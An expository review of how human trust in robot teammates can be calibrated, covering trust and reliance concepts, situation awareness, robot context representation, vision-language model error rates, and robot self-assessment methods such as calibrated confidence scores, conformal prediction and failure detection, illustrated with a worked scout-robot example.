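# Calibrating human trust in robot teammates through context-aware communication and situation awareness

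## Trust, reliability and situation awareness in human-robot teams

A human-robot team is a group in which people and robots each do part of a shared task. Armies use robots in this way for reconnaissance, supply and bomb disposal, and rescue services use them to search places where people cannot safely go. The human member of the team, the teammate, may walk beside the robot or supervise it from a distance. Either way, the teammate must repeatedly decide whether to let the robot carry on or to stop and check. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term trust calibration for both the degree to which a person's trust matches what the machine can do and the process of reaching that match.

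A hypothetical example shows why matching trust to reliability is harder than it looks. A scout robot drives ahead of a patrol and labels each stretch of path passable or blocked. Its labels are right 95% of the time on roads but 60% of the time in tall grass, which hides ditches and rocks. Four out of five crossings are on roads.

| | Roads | Tall grass | All crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 80 | 20 | 100 |
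| Right labels | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Wrong labels | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Share right | 95% | 60% | 88% |

A teammate who has seen only the robot's overall record will trust it at 88% everywhere, which is 7 points too low on roads and 28 points too high in grass. This error can let more mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose the teammate has time to check 20 labels in every 100, and that a check always exposes a mistake. Spreading the checks evenly over the crossings will catch 2.4 of the 12 wrong labels on average, while making them all in the grass will catch 8.

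The 88% figure also depends on the mission. If four in five crossings were through grass, the same robot with the same software would average 67%.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability here means the share of attempts at a stated task, in a stated context, that the robot completes to a stated standard. Context covers the facts about place, mission, people and history that change what an observation, action or message means. The scout therefore has one reliability for roads and another for grass, and both would change if "passable" meant passable for a loaded truck instead of a person on foot.

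Trust is an attitude held by the human teammate. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of automation research, gives a widely used definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions matter, because trust is hardly at issue if the teammate can already see that the road is clear or loses nothing when the robot gets stuck.

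Reliance is behaviour, in which the teammate lets the robot act, or accepts its label, without checking or taking over. Lee and See distinguished reliance from trust because the literature they were reviewing did not. Some writers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is an intention, and others had defined it as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the scout example, the teammate remembers that the robot missed a ditch yesterday (a belief), feels uneasy about its labels in grass (an attitude) and means to check the next one (an intention), but may not do so if the patrol is late. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching a machine on or off also affect whether trust leads to reliance.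 A researcher who observes only behaviour can easily mistake the effect of one of these factors for trust.

Trust also depends on more than a success rate. Lee and See divided its basis into performance (what the automation does and how well), process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it as its designers intended). A teammate who understands that the scout judges the ground from the shape of visible surfaces can predict that grass will cause trouble before it ever has. Reliability in the narrow sense falls under performance, so measuring trust against reliability alone leaves out process and purpose, although reliability is easier to quantify.

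### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See drew the match between trust and capability as a graph. Capability runs along the horizontal axis, trust runs up the vertical one, and a diagonal line marks the points at which they agree. Above the line is overtrust: trust higher than the robot's reliability warrants. Below it is what Lee and See called distrust and many later writers call undertrust. The teammate with 88% everywhere sits below the line on roads and above it in grass. (Putting trust on a percentage scale is a convenience. Nobody's attitude comes as a percentage, and comparing a questionnaire answer with a success rate is a difficult problem of its own.)

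Calibration is the distance from that diagonal. Resolution, a term that Lee and See took from 1998 work by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman, is how strongly trust changes when capability changes. Trust can have good resolution but poor calibration. Suppose a robot's reliability falls by 35 points, from 95% on roads to 60% in grass. One teammate's trust falls by only 5 points, from 80% to 75%, so her resolution is poor. A colleague's trust falls by the full 35 points, from 75% to 40%, so his resolution is good, but his trust is 20 points too low in both places. He needs to learn that the robot is generally more reliable than he thinks, while she needs to learn how much its reliability drops in grass.

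People seem to differ in how much they adjust their trust. Lee and See cite studies in which some participants' trust changed a good deal as the automation got better or worse, while others' barely changed. They also cite evidence that trusting people are not necessarily worse at monitoring automation. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to identify people prone to complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, those people detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but said this still needed to be investigated.

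Specificity describes what trust is attached to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each of a machine's functions separately. For example, the teammate may trust the scout's steering completely but its path labels only on roads. With high temporal specificity, trust changes with the machine's capability from moment to moment instead of settling at a long-run average. Lee and See include changes of context under temporal specificity, since a change of situation can alter what the automation can do. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review from a neighbouring field, likewise treats specificity as the part of the scheme that makes trust depend on context.

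The categories overlap somewhat in the scout's case. A teammate whose estimate stays at 88% everywhere has low temporal specificity and therefore shows no resolution between road and grass. The distinction still helps with diagnosis, because one person may not notice that the context has changed, while another may notice but adjust far too little.

Human-robot researchers quickly adopted this vocabulary. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) traces it from Lee and See to Freedy and colleagues, who in 2007 proposed measures for detecting overtrust and undertrust in work with robots. Although researchers use the same terms, *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda that grew out of a workshop at a 2020 robotics conference, found no shared framework for overtrust and little research on its consequences.

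### Misuse and disuse

The corresponding words for behaviour are older. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or to make biased decisions, and disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation. (They had a further term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without due regard for what this does to the people left working with it.)

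Lee and See open with real cases of too much and too little trust in automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and by Lee and See's account the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers often set alarms without considering how rare the event is. Even if the scout is 95% accurate, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose 2 in 100 road stretches are blocked, and the robot labels 95% of the blocked stretches and 95% of the passable ones correctly. It will then label about 2 blocked stretches and 5 passable ones as blocked, so about seven in ten of its "blocked" labels will be false. A teammate could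 reasonably start to discount these labels, but some of them mark real obstacles.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, includes a table that infers trust directly from such behaviour. Accepting an accurate output counts as proper use and calibrated trust, and overriding it as disuse and distrust. Accepting an inaccurate output counts as misuse and overtrust, and correctly overriding it as calibrated trust. The table works for scoring decisions, but whether trust is calibrated can only be judged over many attempts. A teammate whose trust on roads is exactly 95%, matching the robot's reliability there, and who accepts every label will accept 4 wrong ones in 80 crossings, and the table would count each of the four as overtrust.

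*The more you know* (2019), a study of trust in highly automated driving, treats trust as calibrated when people neither misuse nor disuse the automation. That is a reasonable ideal, but how people use a robot does not always show whether their trust is calibrated. An order to check every label in tall grass would end misuse there without changing anyone's trust. Under fire, a teammate whose trust perfectly matches the robot's reliability may still accept a label that is only 60% likely to be right, because stopping to look would be worse.

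### Situation awareness

To adjust trust to the place, the teammate has to know what the place is and what it means for the robot. Human factors researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. The standard definition is Mica Endsley's, from 1988, and the committee behind the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) builds on it. It has three levels:

- Perception of the relevant elements in the surroundings. The teammate sees on the display that the scout has left the road and entered tall grass.
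- Comprehension of what those elements mean. The teammate understands that a "passable" label is now much more likely to be wrong, because the grass may hide a ditch.
- Projection of what will happen next. The teammate foresees that the scout will reach the low ground by the stream in two minutes and may get stuck there, with the patrol close behind it.

For trust, the second level of situation awareness, comprehension, matters most. A teammate can perceive the grass and still have no reason to think differently about the label. The National Academies committee says more generally that people need an accurate understanding of how reliable an AI system is in a given situation, so situation awareness has to include the machine as well as the terrain.

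### From the robot's context to the teammate's reliance

Can the robot supply that awareness itself? A line of research prominent in the US Army's Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance holds that it can, or at least that it can help. In a survey of the alliance's work, Schaefer, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Context into Artificial Intelligence*, present context-driven AI as important for situation awareness, for appropriate trust and for team performance. They tie the benefit to communication. If a robot does not adequately convey the reasons for its actions, Schaefer and colleagues warn, its behaviour may look ambiguous or wrong to the people around it. Spelled out step by step, the claim is a chain:

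context → self-assessment → message → awareness → trust → reliance

The scout robot's sensors detect tall grass (context). Its software lowers its estimate of the chance that the next label is right from 95% to 60% (self-assessment, the robot's estimate of its chance of success at the current task in the current context). The display shows "tall grass, label right about 6 times in 10" (message). The teammate reads the message, understands it and thinks ahead (awareness), trusts the label less than they would have a minute ago (trust), and sends someone ahead to check before the patrol follows (reliance).

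Any of the five arrows can fail. The software may mistake a patch of grass for a dirt track and still display 95%, which is arguably worse than displaying nothing. The message may be badly worded even when the estimate is right, or the teammate may read it but have no time to act. If each arrow held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time. Evidence for one arrow, such as a finding that people notice a certain kind of message, is therefore weak evidence for the whole chain.

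The researchers closest to this idea have been cautious about its benefits. In *Challenges with Incorporating Context into Human-Robot Teaming*, Schaefer, Chen and colleagues wrote only that context "may also help" people understand a robot's decisions, and they listed at least as many challenges as benefits. In 2022, the National Academies committee listed as an open research question whether an AI system's awareness of its own limits, meaning its ability to track its own performance, can improve coordination with people at all.

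The line of arrows leaves out two complications. First, trust also affects awareness because, as the National Academies committee notes, it influences where people direct their attention. A teammate who trusts the scout at 95% everywhere may stop watching the display and miss the message about the grass, which could have corrected the overtrust. Second, trust has sources besides the robot's messages. The teammate can see the grass directly, may have watched the scout fail there last week, or may have heard about it from another patrol. Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the influences on trust. When a study finds that trust matches reliability well, the robot's messages may or may not be the cause.

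The aim is for trust to match the robot's reliability, which sometimes means less trust. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency (roughly, how well an interface lets a person understand the robot's intent, performance, plans and reasoning), since a person who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) makes the same objection to work on robot explanations that aims to increase trust. An experiment therefore has to measure more than average trust. Suppose a good display changes the teammate's trust in the scout from 88% everywhere to 95% on roads and 60% in grass. Calibration has gone from poor to perfect, but average trust over the 100 crossings is still 88%. A study that compared only average trust before and after would find that the display had no effect.

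## How a robot represents its context

The scout robot can warn a patrol about tall grass only if its software represents tall grass and links it to hidden ditches. Most military robots have lacked such representations. In *Technologies Come Together for Army Robots*, an article from the US defence electronics association AFCEA, Stuart Young of the Army Research Laboratory describes the world in which these robots used to operate as "very metric", full of objects that had no meaning for the robot.

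Young managed the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a research programme that the Army Research Laboratory sponsored for ten years. The programme brought Army researchers together with universities and companies, and aimed to turn robots from tools into teammates that exchange information with people in terms people understand (Quang, Childers and colleagues, *Robotics CTA*, 2022).

In their 2019 survey, Schaefer and colleagues wrote that context helps robots behave more robustly, fit their messages to the team and the mission, and decide faster by filling gaps in their information. They also expected context to give people and robots a shared picture of the task and to improve their joint decisions.

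According to the laboratory's press release on the survey, *Scientists help Soldiers figure out what robots know* (Army Research Laboratory, 2019), the findings would help a later programme develop ways of calibrating trust. Young told AFCEA that the alliance had first aimed for a "super-fancy cognitive architecture" but found it too difficult. The technology it did build fundamentally worked, Young said, but still had "a lot of brittleness".

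### From sensor data to a changed plan

*An Intelligence Architecture for Grounded Language Communication with Field Robots* (Howard, Stump and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that grew out of the alliance. Cameras, laser rangefinders and motion sensors supply the raw data. A neural network finds objects in the camera images and labels each one from a fixed list of just under forty classes, including doors, barrels, debris and weapons. The software then enters each object in a central store with its position, velocity, shape and properties. A property can be uncertain, so the store may hold a probability that a suitcase is heavy instead of a yes or no.

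*Common world model for unmanned systems* (2013) describes a more ambitious model that the alliance had planned earlier. It joins measurements, object meanings and symbols in layers so that a robot can reason over all of them together. Howard and colleagues scaled back an earlier unified design of this kind to find the minimum a robot needs to carry out missions given in ordinary language.

Context includes what objects mean for the robot's job, which a map of labelled objects does not show. The Army's press release distinguishes environmental, mission and social context. For the scout, tall grass beside a stream would be environmental context, the patrol's need to stay hidden would be mission context, and the fact that the man waving is the patrol leader would be social context. In the 2022 architecture, people supplied much of this in words. An operator could tell the robot that a barrel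 was dangerous, or say "I am your commander, follow me", and the software would attach the fact to the right object or person.

In a much more demanding example from Schaefer and colleagues, a soldier reports a hostile threat in the target area, and the robot should respond by changing its route, objective and advice. Howard and colleagues demonstrated parts of this.

| | What the soldier's report should change | What the 2022 robots did |
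|---|---|---|
| Route | Approach the area differently, so that the team stays undetected | Moved to the edge of the road after the command "Go covertly" |
| Objective | Make finding the enemy the main task | Kept the original destination |
| Advice | Guide the team's movements, taking the enemy's likely actions into account | Described scenes, asked about unclear orders and corrected mistaken facts |

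In the route experiment, the robot was already driving to a waypoint when the operator gave the command. The software switched from a planner that looks for the shortest clear path to one that had learned from routes people drove by remote control and that took account of grass and road. Howard and colleagues note that they used "covert" as a stand-in and that this is not covert movement as other fields define it. The hard part of the soldier's example comes earlier, in getting from "there is a threat in the target area" to "drive covertly", and in the experiment the operator did that thinking.

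The messages were also fairly simple. When an operator asked for a report, one robot answered "a house with a food truck parked in a field". When an operator said "drive to the cone" and there were several cones, the software asked which one. Working out how to tell the cones apart took about three minutes in simulation. That would be far too slow under fire, although the software can do some of this work in advance when idle. These were demonstrations, and the one study of the system's interface had only two participants, both already familiar with the robot, so it is very weak evidence of how an ordinary soldier would understand the messages.

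Messages matter because a machine can detect something important without informing the person in charge. Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019) discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams*. The car detected her 6 seconds before impact, but the operator took hold of the wheel less than a second before it. Nobody had programmed the car to share what it had detected, although Lawless and colleagues estimate that it could have done so almost 5 seconds before the operator became aware of the situation.

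### Context as a selector, a prior or a history

Researchers often use "context" to mean different things. In their 2017 paper, Schaefer and colleagues found the word used for a variable that selects the relevant model, a prior over what is likely to be present, and a history of events, each of which a robot's designer would build differently. Lawless and colleagues write that it is not yet settled what shared context means in computational terms, or whether it affects a system's performance.

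A selector uses the context to limit what the robot considers. Once the robot decides that it is outdoors, for example, it considers only the places and object classes that belong outdoors. The scout might have one program for roads, which looks for potholes and parked vehicles, and another for tall grass, which treats a smooth surface as possible cover for a ditch. Switching between programs saves a great deal of computation, but one wrong decision puts the robot in the wrong program for everything it does next. *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) mentions a related use of switching in COSM2IC, a 2022 system that gives priority either to a person's gestures or to the structure of their sentence, depending on the context.

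A prior is gentler. It changes how likely the robot takes something to be before it looks. Suppose the scout's camera shows a dark strip across the path, which could be a ditch or a shadow. On roads, 1 in 20 such strips is a ditch, and in tall grass 2 in 5 are. Suppose also that this particular image is three times as likely to come from a ditch as from a shadow. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of a ditch after the image = odds before the image × 3

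On a road, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%. In grass, they rise from 2:3 to 6:3, or about 67%. The same picture should therefore lead to a warning in grass but perhaps not on a road.

A robot can also be unsure of its context, and Schaefer and colleagues allow for a selector that holds a probability distribution over contexts. If the scout puts the probability that it is in grass at 70% and on a road at 30%, its starting probability of a ditch is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5% = 29.5%, and the image raises this to about 56%. A robot that simply picked the likelier context would use 67%, ignoring the 30% chance that it is on a road.

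Neither approach helps when the patrol leader says "check that one again", because the scout then needs a record of which stretch it last reported on, what it reported and who asked. Schaefer and colleagues cite a 2006 architecture by Fong and colleagues whose "context manager" recorded task status, activities and dialogue. The 2022 system keeps less. It tracks recent utterances well enough to resolve an unclear order or put tasks in sequence, but Howard and colleagues acknowledge that it has no component for managing a longer conversation.

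The scout could use all of these, but they could conflict. For example, its terrain switch might be set to "road" while its history contains two reports of ditches on the same stretch. Schaefer and colleagues considered it an open problem to combine such different things into one coherent representation.

### How a robot gets its context wrong

Most of the work that Schaefer and colleagues reviewed in 2017 assumed a fixed or known set of contexts. If the scout can choose only between road, tall grass and building, it must classify a marsh as one of the three. It will probably choose tall grass and then apply the success rate for tall grass to the marsh. An "unknown" option would avoid this mistake but give the patrol little guidance.

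Schaefer and colleagues argue that a robot working among people for long periods has to add new contexts as it meets new places, missions and human activities. People do this naturally, but a robot that has learned to recognise a marsh still has no record of how well it performs in one when it first crosses it. Any estimate of its chance of success has to come from places assumed to be similar.

A context can also be correct but too coarse or too fine for the task. Schaefer and colleagues point out that "outdoors" is enough for some tasks, while others need "forest" or even a particular location. If the scout can't distinguish anything finer than "outdoors", its best estimate everywhere is its overall success rate of 88%, which is the mistake the badly informed teammate made. But if it divides the 20 grass crossings by height, wetness and time of day, with two values for each, it gets eight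 contexts with an average of 2.5 crossings each, too few to estimate a success rate.

Misreading the context is probably worse for trust, since the robot may explain its mistake convincingly. Suppose the scout mistakes tall grass for a dirt road. Its estimated probability that the dark strip is a ditch drops from 67% to 14%, and the display reads "dirt road, shadow ahead, passable". The explanation is coherent, so a teammate who checks the robot's reasoning will find nothing wrong with it and has to look at the ground to discover the error.

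Lawless and colleagues retell a real case of a confident message based on a misreading. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches, and a screen in a bunker near Moscow flashed "Missile launch" five times. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, did not know the cause, but he reported a false alarm. It is hard to say how often people in a similar position would overrule a robot. In 2017 Schaefer and colleagues were planning to study part of this question using the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that accompanies soldiers. They expected the study to show how a robot's errors in identifying context affect how people evaluate it.

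A robot can sometimes test its model of the world physically. In one experiment by Howard and colleagues, an operator told a robot that two barrels were full. The robot pushed the left one, and the force on its wrist suggested that the barrel was not full. It reported the conflict to the operator and updated its record. A scout with an arm could prod the grass in the same way, if the patrol had time.

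### Inferring context with vision-language models

Vision-language models take in images and text and produce text. They ease the problem of the fixed list, because a model with a large vocabulary can describe a marsh even if no engineer thought to include one. They also bring priors from their training. *RATE-Nav* (2025) uses such a model to help a robot decide when to stop searching an area for an object. In its living-room example, the model ruled out a bed after three images but kept looking for a chair, since a living room is likely to contain one. The context served as a prior here, but a single example doesn't show how often this goes wrong.

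*Narrate2Nav* (2025) trains a model on images, motion commands, and text describing the scene and social cues. The model learns to encode this context in its numerical representation of an image, and it does not write out its reasoning while the robot drives. This suits real-time control, but a teammate has no text about the context to read.

*Dive into the Scene* (2026) gives error rates for two models in a navigation environment. The study compared the models' output with what was actually in the scene and measured the share of samples with each kind of error.

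| Error | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an object that was present | 46.6% | 23.8% |
| Reported an object that was not there | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Gave an object the wrong attribute | 40.1% | 57.8% |
| Missed some of several objects of one kind | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| Missed the object the task was about | 41.7% | 22.6% |

Both models missed objects far more often than they reported objects that weren't there. For the scout, missed objects are the more dangerous error, because an empty stretch on the robot's map would be weak evidence that the path is clear. The error rates also depend on the setting. In a modified version of the environment, the Qwen model missed the task's object in 60.0% of samples. Both models date from 2025 and were built to be small or fast, so I don't expect the best models of late 2026 to have the same error rates.

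Invented objects were more common in *CapNav* (2026), which tests whether models can plan indoor routes for an agent with stated physical abilities. Of 1,500 answers examined from ten model settings, 659 (44%) gave a route that joined places that are not next to each other or ignored the required start or end. In 418 (28%), the model reported an obstacle that did not exist, such as a closed door, and in 191 (13%) it overlooked a real constraint, such as a narrow doorway. Only 10 answers contradicted the description of the agent, so the models evidently handled that description much better than the layout of the space. The invented obstacles are also examples of convincing but wrong explanations, since a closed door would be a good reason for a detour.

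Newer models do better on ordinary photographs. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares older image-description systems with recent multimodal models. The recent models seldom left out a relevant object they had recognised. The Gemini model in the study never mentioned an object without some basis in the image, but it did mistake a lamp for a second gun. The first gun may have made the model more likely to report another, but one example cannot establish this. A patrol that received such a report would have to assume that a second person was armed.

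People also can't fully verify a robot's context by checking the objects it identifies. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested whether models can identify a type of scene from one object alone. When the LLaVA model named the object correctly, it also got the broad category of scene right 96.0% of the time. But the models sometimes got only the object or only the scene right. A scout's display could therefore show the right fence and stream but the wrong label for the ground between them.

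## How a robot estimates its own chance of success

To display "tall grass, label right about 6 times in 10", the scout's software must estimate how often the label is right as well as recognise the grass. A lucky guess and a well-founded judgement both produce the same label, "passable", so without a separate estimate the display can't show how reliable that label is.

In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the Army Research Laboratory, Marusich, Files and colleagues discuss machines whose reliability changes quickly. They write that confidence measures can help people keep up with these changes, but only if accurate measures exist and people can use them. They see many remaining gaps in the availability of accurate measures.

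They also separate uncertainty that comes from the data from uncertainty that comes from the model. Tall grass hides the ground, so the scout's images of it are ambiguous however good the software is. Images of a marsh may be clear but unlike anything in the software's training data.

### Calibrated confidence scores

A confidence score is the robot's stated probability that an attempt will succeed. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the standard definition of a calibrated score:

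P(success | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1

If a robot's estimates are calibrated, then, for example, 80% of the attempts it gives an 80% chance of success should succeed. Trust calibration, by contrast, concerns the teammate's attitude toward the robot.

Nobody can check the definition exactly with a finite number of attempts. Researchers therefore sort the attempts by confidence, divide them into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its success rate. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin:

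ECE = Σ (attempts in bin ÷ all attempts) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. The table shows both for three versions of the scout. All three produce the same labels over the same 100 crossings (95% right on roads, 60% in grass) but report different levels of confidence.

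| Confidence on roads | Confidence in grass | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 88% | 0 | 0.106 |
| 95% | 60% | 0 | 0.086 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.092 | 0.105 |

In the third row, confidence is 4 points too high on the 80 road crossings and 30 points too high on the 20 grass crossings, so ECE is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.092. For the Brier score in the second row, each of the 76 right labels on roads adds 0.05² and each of the 4 wrong ones adds 0.95². In grass, each of the 12 right labels adds 0.4² and each of the 8 wrong ones adds 0.6². The total is 8.6 over 100 crossings, so the Brier score is 0.086.

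The first scout has a perfect ECE, but its score doesn't help the patrol decide where to check. The third is badly overconfident but has a marginally better Brier score than the first, because it gives grass a lower number than roads. Reporting only ECE can therefore make a useless estimate look perfect.

### Raw class probabilities

The cheapest estimate is one that the software already produces. A neural network that classifies images ends by giving each class a raw score, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the scout's network gives "passable" a score of 4 and "blocked" a score of 1, softmax gives

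e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 95%

This 95% depends only on the gap between two scores, not on any record of past success. Softmax also divides the full 100% among its classes, even when the image shows a marsh and neither class fits. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, note that these probabilities need not match accuracy. They list overconfident errors, sensitivity to deliberately manipulated images and poor detection of unfamiliar inputs among the known problems.

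The same issue arises in vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some, such as OpenVLA, produce each movement as a series of tokens, as a language model produces text, and each token has a probability. Zollo and Zemel averaged these probabilities and tested the average as an estimate of the chance that the whole task would succeed. They ran four models on simulated tabletop tasks, with 500 trials for each combination of model and task set.

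Zollo and Zemel tracked OpenVLA's estimates through the course of a task in six of these combinations. Calibration improved sharply in all six until about the halfway point, then levelled off or got worse. Their explanation is that the token probabilities describe the next movement. After a robot arm drops a cup, for example, the model may still assign high probabilities to the tokens for moving the empty gripper to the shelf.

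*SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, includes a harsher test of token probabilities. The test measures how often a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Four ways of using OpenVLA's token probabilities scored between 44% and 53% on familiar tasks and between 50% and 54% on new ones. The best result for another model, π0-FAST, was 69% on new tasks. Some of the poor results may be due to the test using the highest failure score from anywhere in a run, including the late stage at which Zollo and Zemel found the probabilities misleading.

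Developers can correct raw scores after training. Platt scaling fits two numbers, α and β, to a set of past attempts with known outcomes, and replaces each score c with σ(αc + β), where σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate pair for each dimension of movement because they had found the robot overconfident in some and underconfident in others. Temperature scaling uses a single number for all scores.

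This kind of correction can fix a robot that is consistently overconfident. But a single rescaling with a positive α doesn't change how the attempts are ranked. If the raw scores barely separate successes from failures, so will the corrected ones, and the best the correction can do is move them all towards the average, like the scout that reports 88% everywhere. The correction also relies on past attempts, so it may be wrong as soon as conditions change.

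### A second network that predicts correctness

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to predict when the classifier will be right. Warmsley and colleagues describe two versions. ConfidNet, from 2019, learns to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A 2021 method by Webb and colleagues, which Warmsley and colleagues adopted, trains the second network to output 1 when the classifier's label is right and 0 when it is wrong. Both second networks use features that the classifier has already extracted from the image, so they add little computation.

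Warmsley and colleagues compared the second network's scores with raw probabilities on photographs from STL-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as cats, ships and airplanes. The raw probabilities for right and wrong labels overlapped heavily. The second network mostly scored right labels close to 1 and wrong ones close to 0.

The method needs recorded failures as well as successes. Labeled photographs provide both easily for an image classifier, but a robot has to physically attempt a task and fail. To test *SAFE* on a real robot arm, researchers collected 30 failed and 30 successful runs of each of 13 tasks.

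In unfamiliar conditions, the second network can be as wrong as the first. If a marsh produces the same internal features as a dirt track, the second network cannot distinguish them and will output high confidence. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee that a complex system will assess itself accurately in a new situation.

### Ensembles

To build an ensemble, developers train several networks on the same task, or run one network several times with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). They treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of low confidence. This method doesn't require recorded failures, but it takes extra computing time. In the *SAFE* tests, generating ten candidate movements instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, whereas a small network that used the model's internal features added less than a millisecond.

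Zollo and Zemel tried a lighter variant that varied only the wording of the instruction. They rephrased each instruction 20 ways, such as "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup", and averaged the confidence scores. The robot still acted on the original wording. This reduced OpenVLA's ECE by up to about 40%, with smaller and less consistent gains for the other models.

Agreement among networks is weak evidence of success in a new place, because networks trained on the same data tend to share its gaps. Five networks trained on data without marshes could all label a marsh passable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) describes a similar problem with a language model given 20 different prompts for the same decision. In some cases the model never chose the right option, so that option received a probability of zero.

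### Conformal prediction and asking for help

Conformal prediction gives a set of options, with a guaranteed limit on how often the set will leave out the right one. Ren and colleagues used it to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a person for help. The model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a probability. The procedure is then:

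1. Collect past situations in which a person has marked the right option.
2. For each one, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate, ε. Sort the N results from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
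5. If one option is left, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

Suppose the patrol leader tells the scout to check "the crossing by the fence" and there are four. With 19 past situations and an error rate of 15%, q is the 17th lowest result. If q is 0.8, the scout keeps every crossing with a probability of at least 20%. If the probabilities are 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the scout keeps only the first crossing and goes there. With 50%, 35%, 10% and 5%, it keeps two and asks the leader which one they meant.

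The guarantee holds because, if the new situation is drawn from the same source as the 19 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. It therefore falls within the lowest 17 at least 85% of the time. This works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the robot still chose the right plan about as often, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

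In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked for help. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials, which a busy patrol might not tolerate.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the choice of plan and not the movement that follows. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot settled on the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.
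- It assumes that the person who helps always answers correctly.
- It is an average. A scout could meet an 85% target with 95% on roads and 45% in grass if four in five situations were on roads.
- It depends on new situations resembling the old ones. If the patrol moves from farmland into a marsh, the counting argument no longer applies, and nothing in the calculation gives a warning.

### Predicting failure while the robot acts

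Vision-language-action models need self-assessment because their success rates vary widely. *SAFE* reports success rates of 80–90% on tasks the models have trained on and 30–60% on new ones. Its detector is a small network that reads the model's internal features and updates a failure score as the robot moves. The detector trains on successful and failed runs of several tasks and is then tested on others. Two versions averaged 81–82% on familiar tasks in simulation and 77–78% on new ones, compared with about 50% for token probabilities on the same measure.

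*SAFE* uses conformal prediction to set the detector's alarm threshold. This limits the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm, but does not limit missed failures. The measure also does not require the alarm to come before the failure, so a warning may come too late for a teammate to do much about it.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tried to fix both problems. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the failure, and counted an alarm as a detection only if it came no later than the failure. The table gives their early-detection scores, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. An alarm that went off at random at the start of a run would score 20.

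| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | *SAFE* (LSTM version), familiar tasks | *SAFE* (LSTM version), new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| Simulation, new combination of known elements | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| Simulation, new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| Real robot, new task | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

Both detectors lose much of their advantage over chance on new tasks. On a real robot doing a new task, they are only slightly better than a random alarm. The failure times used for these scores are approximate because a Gemini model assigned them from video.

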